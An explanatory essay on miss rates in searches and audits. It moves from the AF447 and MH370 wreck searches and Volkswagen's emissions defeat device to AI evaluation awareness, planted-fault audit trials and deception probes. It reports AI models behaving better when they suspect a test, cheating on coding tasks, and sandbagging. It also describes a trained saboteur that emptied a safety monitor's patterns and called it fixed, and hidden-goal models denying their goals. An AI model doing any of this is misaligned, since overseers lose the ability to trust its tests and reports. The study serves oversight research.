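Stone and colleagues trusted the surface search least. They used Coast Guard tables to calculate the chance that search aircraft would have missed debris drifting from each location. Almost six days without a sighting seemed so unlikely on these figures that they assigned a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. They gave the sonar searches a detection probability of 90% within the areas covered, which they considered conservative because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

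For the hydrophone search, the analysts estimated that a single beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. They capped the chance of detecting a working beacon at 90%, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they were mounted so close together that both would survive or both would fail, the chance was 72%. The analysts thought the second case was three times as likely, so they used a weighted average of 77%.

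This leaves a 23% chance of missing the wreck on one pass. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying the chance of a miss at a location by 0.23 for every search path that came within 1,730 m of it horizontally. The depths and distances in BEA's report imply that two paths came that close to the wreck. If the analysts multiplied for each path, as their description suggests, they put the chance of missing it both times at only 5%. But they also assumed a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, in which case both passes would miss, so their own assumptions imply about 17%. The multiplication would have made the true location look about three times less likely than it should have.

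The analysts had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed neither had worked. BEA planned the 2011 search accordingly, starting at the centre of the circle and leaving out areas that sonar had covered, but not those covered only by hydrophones. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of the second map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found it if they had ruled out the hydrophones' area. The analysts later wrote that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together, as in the table above.

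It is hard to establish whether the failure to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year, as Stone and colleagues claim. Welsh asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the information behind the 2010 rectangle would have produced a different search area. An analysis that assumed the beacons worked would also have pointed away from the wreck. The method helped because the analysts included their doubts about the equipment in the calculation.

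It is still uncertain why nobody heard the beacons. Searchers recovered only one of them. Stone and colleagues report that it gave no signal even with a charged battery, and conclude that both beacons probably failed in the crash. Stone, the lead analyst, adds in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the hydrophones would very likely have detected working beacons. BEA reports that the recovered beacon's signal was abnormal, but calls the examination inconclusive because two years later nobody could tell what state the beacons had been in just after the accident. Recordings of the raw sound might have shown whether the operators missed a faint signal, but the towed hydrophones made none. BEA now considers such recordings essential.

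### The search for MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Automatic satellite signals showed that it had flown on for hours and come down somewhere near a long arc in the southern Indian Ocean. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search, which began that October.

The searchers knew much more about their detector this time. ATSB's *MH370* (2016) explains that every sonar system had to find five targets they had placed on the seabed before it could start work, and again after major maintenance. ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) gives detection probabilities of above 95% where the sonar data were good, about 70% where the terrain could hide debris, and zero in coverage gaps. In the main search area, the gaps and difficult terrain made up only about 1% of the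 seabed.

The ATSB's 2016 review put the overall confidence of detection above 95%. This is the search's sensitivity, the chance of finding the wreck if it was in the searched area. The probability that the area is empty also depends on how likely the wreck was to be there before the search. If that chance was 80% (an invented figure), a failed search with 95% sensitivity would still leave a 17% chance that the wreck was there. The updated probability map excluded the searched areas altogether, which amounts to assuming a sensitivity of 100%.

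This simplification does little harm to the decision about where to search next. A probability of 17% spread over 120,000 km² is about 0.14% per 1,000 km². The review identified a further 25,000 km² to the north as the most likely remaining area. If that area had a probability of 40%, each 1,000 km² would have 1.6%, more than ten times as much.

The experts at the review agreed that this new area needed searching. But the governments of Malaysia, Australia and China had already set a stopping rule in July 2016. According to Australian Aviation, ministers agreed that the search "would not end, but be suspended" if the aircraft was not found in the 120,000 km² area and no credible new evidence identified a specific location. They suspended it on those grounds on 17 January 2017, four weeks after the ATSB published the review.

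The governments followed a rule they had fixed in advance, but the rule did not include probability or cost. It required a "specific location", and evidently an area of 25,000 km² was not specific enough. A rule that weighed the chance of finding the wreck there against the cost of another search might have led to a different decision.

The price of searching changed in January 2018, when Malaysia let Ocean Infinity search north of the earlier area on a "no find, no fee" basis. ATSB's *MH370 search overview* reports that this search ended in May without finding the aircraft, by which time the two searches had covered close to 200,000 km². Under a new agreement from 2025, Ocean Infinity receives $70 million only if it finds the wreckage, according to Inquisitr's *MH370 search resumes more than 12 years after plane vanished* (2026). Malaysia therefore pays no fee for a failed search, so a smaller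 chance of success is enough to make searching worthwhile, as with a cheap medical test.

Ocean Infinity searched for MH370 again in early 2026, and Malaysia extended its agreement with the company by a year from 1 July. The latest search began on 6 December 2026. *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) reports that the ship *Armada 86 05* will search a target area of about 7,429 km² intermittently for a total of 60 days. The transport ministry says that, based on technical assessments, the aircraft is most likely to be in this area, and that it wants to give the families answers.

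### Leaving an area, ending a search, ruling out a location

Searchers can be right to leave an area that still has a substantial probability of containing the wreck, if the next day of searching would be better spent somewhere else. To decide this, they only have to compare areas. BEA was right to stop listening in 2009 once the batteries had presumably run out, because more listening would have achieved nothing in any area.

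A decision to stop searching means that no available search is worth its cost on the present evidence. The decision can change when new evidence or a better detector turns up. It can also change when a company offers to take the financial risk, even if nobody has learned anything new about the wreck.

To conclude that the wreck is not in an area, searchers have to show that the remaining probability of it being there is below a threshold. This requires a prior, a detection probability and an allowance for a broken detector. Searchers also have to know which parts of the area they covered. Similarly, if someone searches an AI system's records but misses some of them, the result provides no evidence about the records they missed.

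Even a well-supported claim of this kind can weaken later. Suppose the area Ocean Infinity is now searching has a 40% chance of containing MH370, the seabed already searched has a 15% chance, and all other places share the remaining 45%. If the new search has a sensitivity of 95% and finds nothing, the probability for the new area falls to 3%, and the probability for the seabed already searched rises from 15% to 24%, although nobody has searched it again.

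## Volkswagen's diesel tests and AI models that recognise a test

People searching for an aircraft wreck only have to judge their own equipment and coverage, because the wreck doesn't change when someone looks for it. But from 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that behaved differently when tested. Their software recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test, so the cars passed for years.

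### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

American regulators certify a car model in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, and a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

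The engineers who exposed the problem were not looking for cheating. European researchers had measured high emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and form smog, from diesel cars on the road. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University, the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to test American diesels to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The project was small, with a proposed budget of about $194,000 and an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

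For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over five California routes, on highways, in cities and in the hills. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), also tested two of the cars on the official cycle in its own laboratory. Two of the three cars were high emitters. The report doesn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two as Volkswagens.

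| Car | NOx on the official laboratory cycle | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | about 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | about 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | not measured | at or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the hills |

Even on its cleanest route, car A emitted about 30 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory, and car B emitted about 14 times as much. The same two cars had passed the laboratory test and failed the road test, so a difference between individual cars could not explain the gap.

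Thompson and colleagues could also discount some ordinary explanations. The cars' own diagnostic systems had also come back clean, with no fault codes. The engines were warm on the road, which should have reduced emissions, since most of the excess in a normal test comes just after a cold start. When car A burned off the soot in its particle filter, its NOx emissions rose by 19% to 90%, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

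Still, the road results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Car C also went far over the limit in the hills, and car B met the limit in cruise control on flat stretches of highway, so difficult driving conditions clearly mattered. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Their measurements showed that the laboratory result was a poor guide to emissions on the road, but did not explain why.

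### Why the recall did not end the investigation

According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update the software. CARB now had a finding, an explanation and a remedy, and could have closed the case.

Instead, CARB tested the remedy. It wrote to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015 that it had begun measuring recalled cars on 6 May, in the laboratory and on the road. The update had lowered emissions somewhat, but NOx on the road was still much too high. CARB then designed its own laboratory test that repeated one phase of the official cycle. Emissions rose as the test went on, although the catalyst was hot enough to work. This test kept the laboratory's controlled conditions but departed from the schedule that the software was written to recognise.

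Volkswagen's recall implied that the cars would now be clean on the road. Passing the official cycle again could not support that claim, because the cars had also passed it before the recall. CARB therefore had to repeat the measurement that had revealed the problem.

When the recall failed this check, the regulators reexamined Volkswagen's explanation. None of the technical issues Volkswagen had suggested accounted for the results, and CARB also wanted to know why the cars' diagnostic systems had not detected the excess emissions. According to the EPA's notice, the two agencies would not approve the 2016 diesel models until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, according to CAFEE's timeline, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device".

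Ending the investigation at the recall would have been an even worse mistake than CARB could have known. In the statement of facts that accompanied its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that employees had used a software update to help existing cars recognise tests, while telling regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

### The miss rate when a subject recognises the test

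Suppose a faulty subject recognises the test and then behaves well with probability a. Otherwise, the check detects the fault with probability s. The check misses the fault if the subject recognises the test and behaves well, or if it doesn't and the check fails in the usual way:

miss rate = a + (1 − a)(1 − s).

If s is 90% and the test is never recognised, the miss rate is 10%. If a is 50%, the miss rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result then lowers a 10% prior only to 5.8%, rather than to 1.1%.

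A better detector helps only a little. Raising s from 90% to 99% reduces the miss rate from 55% to 50.5%, while lowering a from 50% to 25% instead reduces it to 32.5%. Testers in this position should spend their money on a test that the subject is less likely to recognise.

If a subject recognises the test every time, repeating the test can't reveal how the subject behaves outside it. Volkswagen's software recognised the official cycle almost every time, so a was near 1. CARB's laboratory measured car A twice and car B three times on that cycle. The repeats agreed closely, which showed that the instruments were precise but gave no information about emissions on the road.

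### How often AI models suspect a test

For an AI model, *a* is unknown, but researchers have measured parts of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from testing models before release, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In one pre-release test, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

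This rate measures suspicion, which is weaker than recognition. A model that had the same thought during 96% of its real work could not tell tests from real use, and its suspicion would give it no reason to treat them differently. To measure recognition, testers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real use.

Anthropic's figure for the same model is lower because it measures something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's system card, which reports a model's safety tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant the activation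 readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Using 43% as the value of a, with s = 90%, would give a miss rate of 49%. However, the score is not a direct measure of a, because it doesn't show how suspicion affected the model's choice. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, take a risk because it thinks nothing is real, or merely spend a paragraph discussing the scenario. The judge was also interpreting internal readings from a single run, with no comparison run to show what the model would have done if it had suspected nothing.

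cheema makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic reports little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The company does acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Making the test look like real work

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an attempt with three earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The institute built a simulated workplace on top of Petri, an open-source test framework, in which the model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. The models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri itself.

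A model may recognise a test from its surroundings, such as odd file names or an implausible user, or from the task itself. To separate the two, AISI's researchers took summaries of real tasks that its staff had given to Claude and ran them in the simulated workplace. They then asked the models to tell the resulting records from records of real use, either by comparing two records or by judging one at a time. The models could not do so reliably, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary harmless use, evidently because a request to do safety research that might restrict a future model stands out even in realistic surroundings.

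AISI found no research sabotage in any of the three models. Its follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, in 297 scenarios and again found no sabotage that a model had started on its own. The automated judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed them to errors by the judge.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of sabotage after 297 clean, independent trials. That bound applies to scenarios like these, and all four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. The institute writes that it cannot rule out an effect of evaluation awareness on the models' behaviour. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think of it unasked during a task, so this result doesn't show that the models recognised all 297 scenarios at the time,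 though it does remove the strongest argument for assuming that they didn't.

The institute also ran a second kind of test, which started each model partway through a task where earlier reasoning and actions had already begun sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI treats these results as less direct evidence because a model may rarely or never meet such a situation in real use. Even so, three models with a clean record in one kind of test showed problems in another, much as the Volkswagens did.

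### When suspicion changes behaviour

A developer might reply that a model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. Similarly, drivers who know that a speed camera is ahead may have been within the limit anyway. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should still act as if the consequences might be real.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, and the formula allows for it. The quantity a is the probability that a faulty model recognises the test, multiplied by the probability that it then hides the fault by behaving well. Suppose a faulty model recognises 96% of tests (this is AISI's figure for suspicion, so it is only an illustration). With s = 90%, a prior of 10% and no false alarms, the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on how likely the model is to hide the fault once it recognises the test.

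| Share of recognised tests in which a faulty model hides the fault | Miss rate | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 53% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 96% | 9.7% |

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about the test, keep the task the same, and compare its behaviour. Measuring the suspicion more precisely won't answer that question.

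peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot in which a model could complete a programming task by cheating. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share went only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable, so the result probably bears on Mythos 5.2 too.

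If the runs were independent, a tester who ran the honeypot ten times without the extra line would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no cheating. With the line, the chance would be 48%. The announcement had the same effect as an a of about 79% in the formula.

The experiment supports the developer's reply for Fable 5.1, which still cheated almost as often when it recognised the test, but counts against the reply for Fable 5.2. Developers therefore can't measure the effect once and assume it holds for the next version.

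peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have acted as an instruction. A model that reads that someone is measuring its behaviour may conclude that the user objects to shortcuts, and stop taking them for that reason. Adding a different line in a third group of runs, saying for example that a customer will use the code, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If cheating fell just as much, the model would be responding to a hint about what people want, and the clean result would say more about its behaviour in real use.

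The other tasks suggest that Fable 5.2 had not simply become more honest. On most of the honeypots in a larger benchmark, it cheated in almost none of the runs. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that had weaknesses in its scoring and was not designed as a trap. It also made false statements about its solutions, which peralice at first mistook for errors by the automated grader. Someone who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

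Researchers can also run the opposite experiment, reducing the model's suspicion to see whether misbehaviour becomes more common. One way is to make the setting more realistic, as AISI did. Another is to weaken the internal signals that represent being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the model's 2025 system card that misbehaviour rose moderately in some conditions. Weakening these signals can have other effects too, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of weakening unrelated signals by the same amount.

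Without such experiments, people can interpret the same good result in two ways. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after a security incident. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested would explain the improvement.

Bad behaviour in a test doesn't lose its value as evidence in the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Misbehaviour in that case at least shows that suspecting a test doesn't restrain the model.

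### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to pass the test, and there is no innocent reason for a car to act on the fact that it is being tested. Once the regulators knew that the cars recognised the test, they therefore also knew that something was wrong. A language model may suspect a test simply because many tests look artificial and because models learn from texts that discuss how people test AI. Its suspicion makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety, but by itself is hardly evidence of a fault. AISI's evaluators are in the opposite position to CARB's. They know that models can recognise the tests, but they don't know whether there is any sabotage to find.

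Some people at Volkswagen also knew that the cars behaved differently in tests, and regulators gave them a reason to talk by refusing to approve the next year's cars. If an AI model has learned during training to behave better in tests, perhaps nobody at the company knows. Holding back the model's release may push the developer to run the necessary experiments, but it can't produce a confession if nobody knows. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because its answer may also depend on whether it recognises a test.

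CARB could also get a good measurement by driving a car on an ordinary road, where any trip of reasonable length would show the excess emissions. An AI model may do ordinary work for months without a real opportunity to sabotage safety research. Test awareness doesn't affect records of that work unless the model mistakes the work for a test, but the records cover few of the situations that matter most. Staged opportunities cover those situations, but AISI's models could still recognise these opportunities as tests.

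## AI audits tried on models with planted faults

An evaluator who finds no sabotage usually can't tell whether there was any to find. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by having one team train a model to have a hidden fault and a second team audit it without knowing what the fault is. Over many such models, the share of faults that the auditors find estimates the audit's detection rate, and the remainder estimates its miss rate. If the first team also includes some sound models, the share of those that the auditors wrongly flag estimates the false-alarm rate.

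Trying an audit on a model with a planted fault extends Kaur's positive control to the whole audit, including the people who read the results. Without such a control, it is hard to judge how much a clean result shows.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind trial of this kind at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models gave a high score to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which had been left out of this second stage of training. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not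 just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model to explain one of its odd behaviours and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. In the best team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the training documents that revealed the fault, by searching the model's internal features. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked equally well.

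Finding the documents mattered most, because a team that had them could get the complete list of errors. There may be no small set of documents that explains a real hidden aim. The trial also included no model without a fault, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Five models in two hours

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two benign models. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs emptied the lists of patterns the monitor looked for and said the monitor was fixed. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection.

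An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits then had two hours to judge the models, and classified all five correctly. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined the notes into overall reports. The other two saboteurs scored no worse on average than the benign models, which also misbehaved in various erratic ways.

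An average can hide such evidence. Suppose the agent scores each transcript from 1 to 10 and a harmless model averages 2. If a saboteur scores 10 in 21 of 2,100 transcripts and otherwise scores like the harmless model, its average is 2.08. Two harmless models could easily differ by more than 0.08. But someone who reads the highest-scoring transcripts will soon find the sabotage, and this is how the researcher found most of it.

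More transcripts would not have helped, because the average would have stayed at about 2.08. The agent had already found the evidence, but someone still needed to read it.

Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs unaided if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the two benign test models also scored worse than the released model, so that comparison could have raised false alarms about them.

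### An audit that cleared the wrong model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder task. Two of its five models performed below their ability on some tests. The team that built the models tried to make this hard to detect, and gave some of the other models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. The only one of the five models they classified correctly was Oak, which was faulty. They also flagged all three sound models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other faulty one. One of the sound models was a copy of a small reference model that the auditors already knew to be benign, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. They gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging,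 partly because they expected a larger model to perform better.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They showed a model one correct solution to a task and measured how much it improved, expecting a model that underperformed despite having the ability to improve more than one that lacked it. They used this method to identify Cedar as underperforming, and they also stopped suspecting one sound model. But they now cleared Oak, because they had no time to try the method on the one kind of task where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the trial, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

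The auditors' final score was two models judged correctly out of five. In each phase they caught one of the two faulty models and missed the other, and the rest of their errors were false alarms. In the second phase they cleared two models, one of which was faulty. That made the share of faulty models higher among those they cleared (50%) than among all five (40%). With so few models this could be bad luck, but the score gives no reason to trust a clean result from that audit.

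In the trial, training on a single correct solution restored the full performance of both faulty models on the task. This suggests that developers can use such training to find out what a model can do without first deciding whether it is holding back.

### What three out of three can show

If an audit has an independent probability d of detecting each saboteur, it finds three out of three with probability d³. For d = 37%, that is about 5%. Finding all three is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%, or a miss rate as high as 63%.

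| Trial | Faults found | Lowest compatible detection rate | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, four teams on one model | 3 of 4 | 25% | none in the trial |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 37% | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3% | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 3% | 2 of 3 |

By the same reasoning, an auditor with no false alarms on two sound models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. But getting all five models right is evidence of some skill, because an auditor who flagged each model at random with a fixed probability would do so at most 3.5% of the time.

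The trial can't show how skilled the auditors are, though. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 10% and the audit raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is 6.5% if the audit detects 37% of faults, and 0.6% if it detects 95%. To show that the miss rate is below 10%, the auditors would have to find 29 out of 29 different planted faults, and to show that it is below 5%, 59 out of 59. The three saboteurs came from one base model and shared some of their training data, so they count as somewhat fewer than three different faults.

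### Good tools and poor audits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. According to the project summary, the more effective training method reduced confessions to about 1–2% of test prompts, from 51% for one way of planting the behaviour and 9% for the other.

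An automated investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as successful if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

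Some tools that reliably produced good evidence on their own did little for the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- The investigator neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one simple text-completion tool, it never used it.
- Noisy tools led it astray. One tool was meant to make models more honest, but it often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.
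- It had the evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming tests, and a tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, yet the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool's success rate when tested alone is therefore a poor estimate of an audit's detection rate. If a tool finds evidence of 90% of faults and the investigator recognises that evidence half the time, the audit detects 45% of the faults. A trial has to test the whole procedure. Treutlein and colleagues did this and discovered that their agent's summaries left out information that was in its notes.

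AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator always had to offer guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that false alarms can be very common. In its experiment, a blind automated auditor examined a model with no planted quirk and concluded that it had none in only 49% of draws with one prompt and 53% with another. If half of all sound models set off an alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 even when the audit's miss rate is 40%, and it lowers a 10% prior probability of a fault only to 8.2%.

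Human auditors did little better in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of research records, some of which a human expert had deliberately sabotaged. When an alarm meant that the auditor put the probability of sabotage at 54% or more, auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged records and flagged 31% of the honest ones. A clean audit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 and lowers a 10% prior probability of sabotage to 7.3%. Lowering the alarm threshold to 30% raised detection to 82% but false alarms to 73%, and a clean audit still lowers the same prior only to 6.9%.

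Adding auditors helped less than expected. Individual audits missed 74% of the planted faults they could have found, and each sabotaged record had between three and six audits. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, the auditors together would have missed about a quarter of them. They missed 48%, so some faults were probably too hard for almost all of these auditors to find. But one AI model fully identified two faults that no human had even partly identified.

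### How a probe's alarm level works

An interpretability probe skips the transcript and reads the model's activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how researchers train a probe to detect lies. They instruct a model to answer some questions honestly and others deceptively, and record its activations at one layer, a long list of numbers h. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

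w · h + b

tends to be high for lies and low for honest answers. Finally they run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations and set the alarm level so that only a chosen share of them, often 1%, scores above it. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms and increases misses.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC averages over all alarm levels, it doesn't give the miss rate at the level in use.

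In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked whether the agents' reports matched what they had done. Nobody had trained these agents to mislead. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 misleading runs and 295 others. But its alarm level applied to single turns, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so false alarms could add up over a run. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that false alarms on different turns are independent.

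| False alarms per harmless turn | Misleading runs caught | Harmless 16-turn runs with an alarm | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Probability after a clean run (10% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 15% | 0.95 | 9.6% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 28% | 0.60 | 6.2% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 56% | at most 0.18 | at most 1.9% |

At the strictest setting, a clean run from this probe is almost worthless as evidence. At the loosest setting it is good evidence, although 37 detections out of 37 are still consistent with a miss rate as high as 7.8%. The loosest setting also flags more than half of all harmless runs for a second look, which may be acceptable if the second look takes little work. If a developer reports only the AUROC, readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

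Small errors in setting the alarm level can also distort a published result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm level and, after correcting it, measured a detection rate of 73.2%. The correction raises the likelihood ratio of a clean result from 0.04 to 0.27, so the original figure made a clean result look almost seven times as strong as it was.

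### Which lies a probe can detect

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best recent figures in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 labelled transcripts. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks where researchers had told an agent to pursue a hidden side task. The team also tested eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of these models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the eighth.

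One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with users of the free version. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked, it caught 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users, in which case its denial isn't a lie. A lie detector would then miss the fault, because it finds only faults that the model knows about in the situation where someone asks. An auditor who asked as a free user would get a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 1, even though the model had the fault.

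Cooney and colleagues had found a similar weakness in earlier probes. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 0.5. Two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when the lying came from training. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers had selected these cases by checking that the reasoning revealed the lie.

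A probe may also miss kinds of deception unlike those in its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The larger gain comes partly from hindsight, since the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but they found a similar advantage on synthetic data when they knew the type of deception in advance.

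A good probe is also of little use if auditors do not trust it. In the trial by Taylor and colleagues, the faulty model Cedar had clearly raised probe scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to other models' harmless habits, and the auditors could not establish how reliable the probes were, so they largely disregarded them and cleared Cedar.

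### Using known cases instead of planted ones

If a fault is common enough, researchers can measure a miss rate without planting anything. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language-model monitor that reads records of cybersecurity tests and flags attempts to cheat, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI staff identified cases of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how often the monitor misses cheating. They don't publish the estimate, but they describe the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

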